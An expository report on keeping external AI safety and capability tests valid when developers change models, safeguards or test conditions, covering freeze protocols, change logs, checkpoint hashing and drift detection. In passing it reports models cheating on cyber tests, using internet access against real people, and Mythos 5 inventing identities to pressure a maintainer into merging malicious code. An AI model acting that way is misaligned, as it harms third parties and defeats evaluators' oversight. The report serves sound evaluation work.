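The patch cut the success rate of the old attacks by 20 points, from 30% to 10%, and of the new attacks by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. A tester who ran only the old attacks on the old version and the new attacks on the new version would see a fall from 30% to 25% and might conclude that the patch had barely helped. The fall is only 5 points because, on the new version, the new attacks succeed 15 points more often than the old ones, which offsets most of the 20-point cut.

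The patch may also work better against one set of attacks than the other. Here it cut the success rate of the old attacks by two-thirds but that of the new attacks by only half. If the patch detected only the old attacks, the gap would be far larger, because the top row would fall almost to zero and the bottom row would barely change.

Three of the four numbers are easy to get. The tester already has the result of the old attacks on the old version from round one, and can run both old and new attacks on the new version in round two. The fourth number comes from running the new attacks on the old version, so the developer has to keep that version running, with its original classifiers and system prompt as well as its weights. This is one use of the stable access that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Without it, the tester can still report what the patch did to the old attacks, but can't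 tell how much the patch weakened the new ones.

Testers usually develop new attacks against the new version, so some of them may exploit a weakness that the patch introduced and fail on the old version. A low figure in the bottom left of the table would then suggest that the patch had opened a hole. It's best to run all four combinations in the same few days, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. OpenAI's test of one jailbreak on three configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to a single row of such a table. It isolates the effect of the safeguards against that jailbreak, but not against whatever attackers would have tried next.

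### The changing scores of GPT-5.5

UK AISI's cyber results for GPT-5.5 are an example of several scores being published under one model name. OpenAI and UK AISI published four sets of figures within about eleven weeks. The expert tasks are self-contained hacking challenges at the highest of UK AISI's four difficulty levels, and the percentages are average success rates.

| Publication | Expert tasks | The Last Ones |
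| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's launch card, 23 April 2026 | 66.7% ± 15.9% | 1 of 10 |
| UK AISI's own report, as The Decoder described it | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| UK AISI's article on the pace of progress, May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, 9 July 2026 | 85.0% ± 11.6% | 2 of 10 |

Chance could easily explain the last column, if these were separate sets of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in five will get one, two or three successes in 77% of such sets. The 3 of 10 might also come from a separate variant, since a chart description in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber". UK AISI's article calls it GPT-5.5.

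The first change in the expert score is also small. In April, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts, which corresponds to 19 of 21 tasks. Five attempts at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts, so 66.7% is 70 successes and 71.4% is 75. GPT-5.4's score was 52.4% in both publications, which suggests that the tasks and scoring had stayed the same. UK AISI may have run GPT-5.5 again or received another checkpoint. Mythos Preview's expert score had earlier changed by about as much, from the 73% UK AISI first gave to 68.6% in its report on GPT-5.5.

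The jump to 85.0% is harder to explain. Five attempts at each of 21 tasks can produce 84.8% or 85.7%, but not 85.0%. That score is possible with 20 tasks, so UK AISI probably changed the set. Dropping one task would not account for the whole rise, because even if GPT-5.5 had failed that task every time, removing it would raise 66.7% only to 70.0%, and 71.4% only to 75.0%. Luck is also unlikely to explain it. Rerunning the same system on the same tasks about 100 times would typically move the score by six or seven points at most, and the score rose by 18 points.

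The overlap between the published margins of error doesn't settle whether the difference between the April and July scores is real. The April margins match a calculation that treats the 21 tasks as a random sample of all possible expert tasks, so they mainly reflect how much the score might differ with other tasks. If the April and July tests used mostly the same tasks, most of that uncertainty cancels out when the scores are compared.

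So something else probably changed, and neither OpenAI nor UK AISI gave a reason alongside the figures. UK AISI may have replaced several tasks, improved the software through which the model works, or raised the token limit. In April, OpenAI reported a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt on these tasks and noted that scores were still rising at that limit, while in July it gave no limit. Or the model may have been different. In April, UK AISI had what OpenAI called a "representative launch checkpoint", alongside one with reduced refusals. In the July card, OpenAI notes that figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and "may vary slightly from values published in previous cards". But an 18-point difference is more than slight, and it's unclear whether the note applies to UK AISI's results.

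OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5.5 also changed between April and July. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about violent crime, the share of acceptable answers fell from 97.9% to 94.0%, so the share of unacceptable answers nearly tripled, from 2.1% to 6.0%. The scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same test were exactly the same in both months. OpenAI most likely reran the test on GPT-5.5 and reused the older figures for the other models. Even so, the drop could be due to a change in the model, a change in the grading, or chance.

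These discrepancies matter most to anyone comparing GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 95.0% on the expert tasks. That is 28.3 points above GPT-5.5's launch score but only 10 points above its July score, so almost two-thirds of the apparent gain disappears when both models' scores come from the same publication. On the violent crime prompts, Sol's 93.4% looks clearly worse than GPT-5.5's launch score but about the same as its July score. The July comparisons are better, provided OpenAI and UK AISI tested both models in the same way, as they presumably did.

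### Changes on the tester's side

Testers also change their own tests, sometimes because they have to. Until summer 2026, UK AISI normally gave models open internet access in its cyber tests so they could download tools as a real attacker would. In late July it found that models had used this access against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

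This was clearly the right decision, but it makes scores from before and after harder to compare. A model that can't freely download tools may score lower than an equally capable model did in June. It also has fewer chances to cheat by looking up solutions online, so some of the lost score may never have reflected real skill. The two-by-two design works here too, with old and new test conditions in place of old and new attacks. If UK AISI reruns a model from before the summer under the new restrictions, the drop in its score gives a rough estimate of their effect. The effect may be larger for newer models if they make better use of the internet.

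Some changes on the tester's side are accidents. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had meant to run hacking challenges offline, but a fault in the test environment let the models reach the public internet. The test conditions would have been wrong even if the developer had frozen every part of its system.

The scoring method is also part of the test, so changing it can change the result. Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests attempted it at least some of the time. UK AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, so that cheating doesn't inflate them, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It also built an automated monitor to measure how often models try to cheat, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. Two versions of that monitor would give different cheating rates for the same transcripts.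 *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that if an AI system revises both itself and the criteria for judging it, a higher score may reflect the new criteria and no real improvement.

Testers can't avoid this by never changing anything, because models become too capable for existing tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat UK AISI's hardest cyber range when it was new. When testers introduce a harder test, they can also run an older model on it. The July results for GPT-5.6 Sol included a range called "Doing Life", which has extra security such as antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in one.

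OpenAI follows the same rule when it forecasts how often a new model will break its content policies. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, has GPT-5.5 and the new model each write the final answer again, and compares the two simulations rather than comparing a simulation with real use. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April, but it could still compare the two models because it had rerun the old one.

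UK AISI keeps part of its cyber suite constant for this reason. When it compared freely downloadable models with the leading commercial ones in summer 2026, it used 70 of its 96 tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so that it could set the results beside older ones. Such a low limit understates what the newest models can do. UK AISI therefore repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, and each downloadable model still matched the same commercial models as before, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

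## Freezing the system or recording its changes

To help testers keep the results for each version separate, the developer can agree to a freeze, a stated period in which the configuration will not change, or keep a change log, a dated record of every change to the configuration under test. It can also combine the two by freezing some parts of the system and logging changes to the rest.

Freezing the weights alone isn't enough. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, lists several ways a model can get worse without retraining. They include quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), bugs in the software that runs the model, and configuration changes by the company hosting it. A freeze agreement should therefore specify the checkpoint and its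 numerical precision, the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, the account rules, the tools and the token limits.

The freeze should start only after the tester's set-up checks have passed. UK AISI received GPT-5.5's final safeguards with a configuration fault, and a freeze from the first hour would have preserved the fault.

### Four protocols

| Protocol | When the developer may change the system | Suits | Main drawback |
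| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full freeze | Only after the test, except in defined emergencies | Capability and alignment tests | The tested version ages |
| Freeze within rounds | Between rounds | Safeguard tests | Fewer attempts on each version |
| One frozen and one live endpoint | Any time, on the live endpoint only | Long tests of a fast-changing system | Two systems to run and test |
| Free change with notice | Any time, if it tells the tester | The last days before launch | The tester can't plan |

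For a full freeze, the developer lists an identifier for every component, the tester checks the set-up, and both agree on the hours when the freeze begins and ends. The developer keeps working on newer versions elsewhere. The two also agree in advance what counts as an emergency, such as a security hole in the test server. If one occurs, the tester closes the current set of results and starts another.

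A full freeze gives the most precise result, but the tested version may be weeks old by launch. It also wastes safeguard testers' time, because once they have found a universal jailbreak, they learn more from attacking the repaired system than from finding more jailbreaks in the unrepaired one.

Developers can freeze the system within each round of testing, for perhaps three or four days. The testers then hand over the attacks that worked, the developer patches the system and supplies new identifiers, and the next round begins. Each round measures the attack success rate less precisely than a test of a single frozen version would, because the attempts are split between rounds. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time and the tester can make 400 attempts in total. On a single frozen version, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points. Two rounds of 200 attempts have a margin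 of 4.2 points each, and four rounds of 100 have 5.9. Splitting a fixed number of attempts equally over *k* rounds multiplies each round's margin by about √*k*, if the success rate stays similar.

The developer can also run two endpoints (addresses to which a tester's software sends requests), one serving a frozen copy and the other the newest version. A tester who can make 50 attempts a day might make 40 on the frozen copy and 10 on the live endpoint. Over eight days, the tester would make 320 attempts on the frozen copy, enough for a margin of 3.3 points in the same example. The 80 attempts on the live endpoint would be spread over however many versions it had served, so they would be too few to measure any one version well. But they would probably show if an attack that used to work half the time had stopped working.

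The frozen endpoint also lets testers try new attacks on an old version, which helps them separate a patch's effect from their own improvement. UK AISI already asks developers for access to a helpful-only model alongside the one they will deploy, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off. Those two versions differ in safeguards rather than age, but a developer that can host both could presumably host an older copy as well.

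Under free change with notice, the developer changes the system whenever it likes and promises to tell the tester. A workable promise might be to give notice before any planned change and within an hour of any unplanned one. When notified, the tester ends the current batch, decides which results the change invalidates, and reruns those tests first.

If a tester learns of a change a week late, they can still sort the attempts correctly, provided every attempt has a timestamp and the developer supplies the exact time of the change. But the tester may have spent that week on tests that the change made pointless. Timestamps can't separate the versions during a gradual rollout, when for an hour or so some requests reach the old version and some the new one. The developer can solve this by attaching a configuration identifier to every answer.

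### Matching the protocol to the test

Capability testers mostly need the checkpoint, tools and token limits to stay fixed. The developer can change the classifiers freely if they are off during testing. The case for a full freeze is strongest in human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task compared with, for example, an internet search. If the model changes halfway through, participants who started early and late will have had different help, and the researchers can't restart the study with the same people because they will remember what they learned.

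Alignment tests also benefit from a full freeze, because measuring rare behaviour takes many attempts. For these tests, the system prompt has to stay fixed too.

Testing in rounds suits safeguard testers better, because much of their job is to find weaknesses and get the developer to fix them. But a developer that has frozen the checkpoint can retrain only the classifiers, not the model's own refusals. One option is to freeze the reduced-refusal version for capability tests and let the safeguarded version change between rounds, so that safeguard testers can test the fixes.

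Testing in rounds doesn't work when time is very short. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which left no room for a round, a patch and a second round. In such cases, safeguard testers can probably get no better arrangement than one where developers change the system freely but give them notice, which is still much better than free changes without notice.

### The change log

Any protocol needs a change log, since even a full freeze can have emergencies. The developer has to write it, because only the developer can see every change. Each entry needs six fields:

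- Time: when the change began and when it had reached every server, in one agreed time zone.
- Component: checkpoint, system prompt, classifier, account rule, tool or setting, and which endpoints the change affected.
- Reason: enough for the tester to judge what to rerun. "Blocks a jailbreak reported on day 4" is more useful than "safety improvements".
- Old and new identifier: a label that never refers to two different things. If the developer reverses a change, the old label returns, and the tester can combine the results from before and after the interruption.
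- Tests already run: which tests the tester had finished or was running on the old version. The tester fills in this field.
- Notice: who received it, and when.

In the invented example below, a tester has ten days and needs the first two for set-up. From day 3 the tester makes 50 attempts a day, between 09:00 and 17:00, to get prohibited biological information out of the system. The developer has frozen the checkpoint for the whole window and agreed to change other parts only between rounds, which end on days 5 and 8. P stands for a version of the system prompt and F for a version of the biology classifier.

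| Time (UTC) | Component | Reason | Old → new | Tests already run | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 3, 08:00 | All | Set-up passed, freeze begins | None → P1, F1 | Set-up only | Lead tester, day 2, 17:00 |
| Day 5, 19:00–19:20 | Biology classifier | Blocks a jailbreak reported on day 4 | F1 → F2 | 150 attempts on P1, F1 | Lead tester, day 5, 15:00 |
| Day 7, 13:10–14:00 | System prompt | Emergency: model deleted files in an internal trial | P1 → P2 | 76 attempts on P1, F2 | Lead tester, day 7, 13:40 |
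| Day 8, 19:00–19:10 | Biology classifier | F2 refused too many harmless questions | F2 → F3 | 69 attempts on P2, F2 | Lead tester, day 8, 16:00 |

After the last change, the tester made 100 attempts on P2 and F3. The remaining five of the 400 attempts fell within the 50-minute rollout on day 7, when the tester couldn't know which system prompt the model was using.

The log lets the tester report a success rate for each of the four configurations instead of a single rate for all 400 attempts. They might also combine the results for some configurations. For example, the new system prompt is about deleting files, so it probably has little effect on biology questions. If rerunning some earlier attacks supports this, the tester can count all 150 attempts on classifier F2 together, including the five uncertain ones. The log also shows that the developer broke the agreed protocol once, for a stated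 reason, and told the tester half an hour after the change began.

The fix on day 8 loosened a safeguard. A tester who knew only that "the classifier was updated" might assume F3 was at least as strict as F2 and spend the last two days on something else.

Testers should log their own changes in the same way. The International Network recommends giving evaluations version numbers that distinguish major design changes from bug fixes, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. If the tester's software and the developer's classifier both change on the same evening, the two logs will at least show that either change could have moved the score.

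Developers may unintentionally leave changes out of a log. For example, an engineer who adjusts how traffic is shared between servers may not know that a test is under way, or that the adjustment matters. The log is more likely to be complete if the developer's deployment software creates entries automatically and someone confirms every day that there were no other changes. Without this confirmation, a day with no entries could mean either that nothing changed or that nobody recorded the change. Testers can also use statistical methods to look for unannounced changes.

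### Identifying a checkpoint without revealing it

A cryptographic hash is harder to misuse than a label such as F2, which works only if the developer applies it consistently. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit produces a very different one. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different files with the same string, or to recover unknown model weights from a string. The developer can therefore publish the string without revealing the model.

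The procedure is short:

1. Before the test, the developer computes the hash of the checkpoint and gives it to the tester or publishes it.
2. The tester prints the hash in the report, beside the results.
3. At launch, the developer publishes the hash of the released checkpoint. If the two match, the files are identical.
4. If anyone disputes this later, an auditor inside the company computes the hash again from the stored files.

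Hashing a checkpoint takes little time. At one gigabyte per second, a computer would need about 33 minutes to hash a two-terabyte checkpoint. But the developer has to keep the file, because the hash can't be checked once the checkpoint is deleted.

Short or predictable components need an extra step. If a classifier's threshold is a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, there are only 101 possibilities, and anyone could hash all of them to see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number *r* to the content *m* before hashing both together:

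*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

The developer publishes *c* and keeps *r* secret. An outsider would now have to guess *r* as well as *m*, while an auditor who receives both can quickly check them against *c*. To identify a whole configuration, the developer can list such strings, one for each component, and hash the list. If only the system prompt changes, the developer can release the old and new lists to show that every other entry is the same.

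A hash does not prove that the endpoint serves the hashed file. A developer could publish the hash of checkpoint A and answer the tester's requests with checkpoint B, deliberately or because of a routing mistake. A hash also does not measure how much a change matters. A week of retraining changes the hash, but so does saving the same weights in another file format, even if the model behaves identically.

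To confirm that the file produced the answers, someone has to inspect the servers, or the developer has to use more elaborate technology. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware, can sign a statement of what it has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from the weights with the published hash, without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues discuss both tools as ways of giving testers more access without exposing secrets. They conclude that the tools probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. For now, a hash mainly stops a developer from later claiming that a different checkpoint was tested.

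### What the public report should include

Readers don't need the whole log, and some of it could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that detailed documentation of safeguards can make them easier to exploit. But a reader can't judge whether a result still applies without knowing roughly what changed and when. A public report should carry over:

- the agreed protocol, and any departures from it
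- the identifier and test dates of each configuration
- the date and component of each change, even if the reason stays secret
- the number of attempts and the result for each configuration
- the tests that nobody repeated after the last change
- the identifier of the released configuration, and how it differs from the last one tested.

In the hypothetical test, someone deciding whether to trust the released system would mostly care about the 100 attempts on the last configuration. They couldn't separate those results from a total for all 400 attempts.

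The last two items are the easiest to leave out, because the tester may finish before the developer settles on a final version. The developer could then add them to its own system card. For the invented test, two sentences would be enough: "Testers made their last 100 attempts on P2 and F3. We released the model with P3 and F3, and no external tester has examined P3."

### Guidance on notice of changes

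Most existing guidance covers what testers should record rather than what developers should tell them. The International Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of their own test code. It also wants them to document whether safeguards were on or off, and justify the choice. They should compare early results with published scores to catch a badly configured model.

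This advice is sensible for a released model, but for an unreleased one, the "model version" is whatever name the developer supplies, and the only scores available for comparison may be the developer's own. The guidance does not require developers to announce changes. It also does not cover safeguard tests, the tests during which changes are most common.

The Network built on a CAISI draft, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and its intended readers include developers' technical staff as well as outside evaluators. CAISI, now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is working on uplift studies. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the draft announced in NIST's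 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" means superintelligence). Testers who want developers to give notice of model changes could ask for it in their comments, since changing a model midway does so much harm to these studies.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests may require a "near-identical" version of the model, while testers using their own methods may need only a "representative" one. For attacks on safeguards, it suggests a model with representative safeguards in place. But its report does not define how close either version has to be, and it contains no procedure for freezing the model or giving notice of changes. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to give that notice, so a common definition from them would be more useful than another recommendation to testers.

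UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of a longer paper, recommends that developers list their safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective over time. It also recommends reassessing the safeguards regularly, mainly because attackers develop new jailbreaks. The summary does not mention telling a tester when the safeguards themselves change.

AEF-1, the standard for external evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). A tester could reasonably argue that an endpoint that changes without notice fails this requirement, because nobody can tell which system's characteristics are being assessed. An explicit requirement to notify testers of changes would make this argument unnecessary.

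### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. It reviews many devices before sale, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change normally has to apply again. This works badly for software that its maker regularly retrains. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

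The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, including the results a change must achieve and how users will learn about it. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If a change fails its tests or goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer can't make it under the plan.

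A tester and an AI developer could write a small plan of this kind before a test. For example, the plan could let the developer fix typos in the system prompt at any time. The developer could also retrain a classifier on reported jailbreaks at any time, provided the new classifier blocked at least 95% of those attacks and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by at most one percentage point. Any new checkpoint would fall outside the plan and start a new round of testing. Reynolds similarly suggests declaring in advance which changes will trigger a retest.

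Such a plan settles in advance which changes are acceptable and what has to happen after a change is made, so nobody has to negotiate this just before a launch. The tester would still report the old and new classifiers' results separately.

The comparison has limits. Many AI medical devices do one narrow task, such as finding a certain abnormality in a scan, so a manufacturer can check an update against cases with known answers. A general-purpose model has no comparable single measure, and attackers adapt to its safeguards, whereas tumours don't change to evade a scanner. Developers can't describe a patch for a jailbreak that nobody has found yet, although they can describe how they will test it. The FDA can also enforce its plans, while most external testers of AI models have no such power.

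Companies in regulated industries also face this problem when they build general-purpose models into their products. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that an update to the model or its prompts can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code. A large enough shift may require a new assessment or notice to a regulator. Like an external tester, a hospital software company in that position needs the model's developer to freeze the system or record its changes.

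### Developers' objections

A freeze can delay urgent fixes. The delay matters least for unreleased models. If only testers can reach the frozen copy, a jailbreak that still works on it harms nobody, and the developer can meanwhile fix the version it plans to release. The delay matters more when a frozen classifier also protects public models. The developer should then patch the public models at once and keep the old classifier running only for the tester. If it can't separate the two, it should break the freeze and log the change, because no test result justifies leaving a known vulnerability open to the public.

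Freezes also take up computing capacity, especially with two endpoints. If a model needs two terabytes of memory and each chip has 200 gigabytes, one copy needs at least ten chips. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, ten chips cost $12,000 for ten days. A copy fast enough for serious testing might need 20 times as many chips, which would cost $240,000. A leading AI company can afford that, but chips may be scarce in the weeks before a launch. The developer also has to maintain old versions of the surrounding software.

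Staff time may be the tighter constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may lack people with the experience to manage outside access securely, or that those people may be busy. They suggest that shared standards could reduce the time spent negotiating terms. A standard change log would help for the same reason, particularly if the deployment software fills in most of it.

The objection that a freeze can delay a release is harder to answer. An early freeze need not delay anything, because the developer can keep working on other versions. Delay becomes more likely if testers insist on examining the exact configuration that the public will get. Suppose they require three unchanged days before launch, and the developer finds a flaw with one day left. The developer can fix the flaw and restart the three days, or launch on time with the flaw. A strict rule would reward launching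 with the flaw. Testers with no legal right to access also risk losing it if their requirements repeatedly delay releases.

It would be better to let the developer make the fix, rerun the known attacks on the new version, and state publicly that external testers had not tested it further. For the most dangerous models, a longer delay is reasonable. Astra had already been delayed by several weeks, so giving testers three more days to examine the final version would have added little.

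## Checking for changes nobody announced

A change log can only record changes that somebody knows about. In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made several models' answers worse, though nobody had meant to change anything. One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August, according to a status notice that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic status*. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September.

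According to the notice, the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to that model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Someone testing Sonnet 4 that month would have had an empty change log, and a hash of the checkpoint would presumably still have matched, since the faults were in the serving systems.

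A tester who has only an endpoint can still look for changes by sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the answers. A model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the comparison has to be statistical.

### Changed behaviour and changed ability

People easily misread such comparisons. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the model became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

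Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, found that all 500 numbers in the test questions were prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on primes and 0% on composites, and one that calls every number composite does the reverse. On an equal mix both score 50%, though neither can identify primes.

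*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), distinguishes capability from behaviour, since a model may have an ability and not display it in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost abilities, but they agreed that its behaviour had changed on certain prompts. James Zou, who co-wrote the study they were assessing, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

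An external tester can use the study's method without accepting the popular conclusion drawn from it, because prompts that reveal a change can be useless for judging whether it was an improvement. The guessing habit did change between March and June, so a tester who pooled answers from both months would have mixed two systems.

### A daily set of check prompts

The simplest method is to write a fixed set of prompts whose answers a program can score, then send them to the model every day with the same settings. The tester compares each day's share of correct answers, or of refusals, with the first day's.

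The number of prompts depends on the size of the change the tester wants to catch. Suppose the model passes 50% of the checks on the first day and the tester wants to notice a fall to 40%. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. For two independent samples, each needs about

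*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Here that is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the tester needs about 390 prompts in each sample. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number: noticing a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560.

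That is a lot for a tester who can make only 50 attempts a day, as in the earlier examples. A very large sample on the first day reduces the number needed on each later day to about 195. The tester can also reduce the number needed by comparing answers prompt by prompt. If 15% of prompts go from pass to fail and 5% go from fail to pass, the score still falls by ten points, but about 155 prompts are enough to detect the drop. This method helps only if the model answers most prompts consistently.

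Rewording the same questions is a poor way to get more prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of each question but counts the question as the independent unit, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. So 390 paraphrases of 65 questions give a tester less information than 390 different questions. Kaplan also runs a null test, comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is only noise. A tester could run this test on the first day, before the model has changed.

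Testing every day makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Over 20 days it is 64%, and with five separate checks a day for ten days it is 92%. These figures assume the tests are independent. When every test uses the same first-day sample, one unlucky sample can cause alarms day after day, which is another reason to make that first sample large.

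The tester can require stronger evidence each day. Dividing the 5% by ten days gives a daily level of 0.5%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5% but raises the number of prompts in each sample from about 390 to about 660. Alternatively, the tester can collect a fresh sample after an alarm and announce a change only if that sample differs too.

Check prompts can reveal only changes that affect the answers to them. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. One-line questions might well have missed that. In Kaplan's own experiments, a small reasoning model fine-tuned on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful still answered as if all the advice had been correct. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily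 as the harmful share grew. A tester should therefore run the check prompts with reasoning on and off.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Scoring each answer as right or wrong throws away most of what the model wrote. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the full text instead. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a reference system and from the endpoint, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

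*D* = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

It compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers from the same sample match at 15 positions on average, for each of the two samples, and answers from different samples match at only 12. Then *D* = 15 + 15 − 24 = 6. If both samples came from the same system, all three averages would be about 15 and *D* would be about zero.

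To find out whether 6 is a large value of *D*, the tester randomly shuffles the answers to each prompt into two new groups and recalculates *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of the 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.8%, and the tester concludes that the systems differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including watermarking and heavy quantisation. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It could detect fine-tuning on code from how the model continued Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of the change.

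Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024. The endpoints came from nine companies and all served Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of the published weights. Eleven of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance didn't always mean a large difference in coding accuracy, because models can be wrong in different ways.

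An unreleased model has no published weights to serve as a reference, so the tester can use the endpoint's own answers from the first day instead, which the method allows. This comparison shows whether the system has changed since that day, but not whether it was the right system to begin with.

A cheaper method, from October 2026, is to ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models consistently favour some options even when asked to choose at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five such questions to an endpoint 50 times each and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question. They ran a chi-squared test on each question and combined the five p-values into one. The method distinguished all 16 models they tried from one another, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. An audit cost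 between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they calculated.

The researchers also changed settings while keeping the model the same. Every large change they tried on GPT-6 Sol, such as a new persona in the system prompt, led to an alarm in every audit. These alarms are a nuisance for a customer who only wants to know which model is running, but they help an external tester, who needs to know about system prompts too. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, some large changes never led to an alarm, and minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, did so in at most 31% of audits.

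A tester can compare an agent's actions instead of its words. *AgentProv* (2026) gives a model the same situations repeatedly, records which tool it chooses, and measures the distance between two sets of choices.

### Ranking answers against known weights

If the tester has a trusted copy of the weights, one answer per prompt from the endpoint can be enough to detect a change. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each and generate 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy on their own machine. They score every answer by how unexpected its words are given the trusted copy's predictions, then rank each endpoint answer among the 100 local answers to the same prompt.

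If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 93 of the local answers, its rank is 0.93. When both systems are the same, a rank of 0.93 is as likely as 0.12 or 0.50, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they do. Too many ranks near one end suggest that the endpoint is running something else.

In the experiments, an altered model supplied anywhere from none to all of the answers. Averaged over that range, the test detected hidden jailbreaking instructions 86–90% of the time and 4-bit quantisation 39–64% of the time. For two of the three models, it detected 8-bit quantisation only about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

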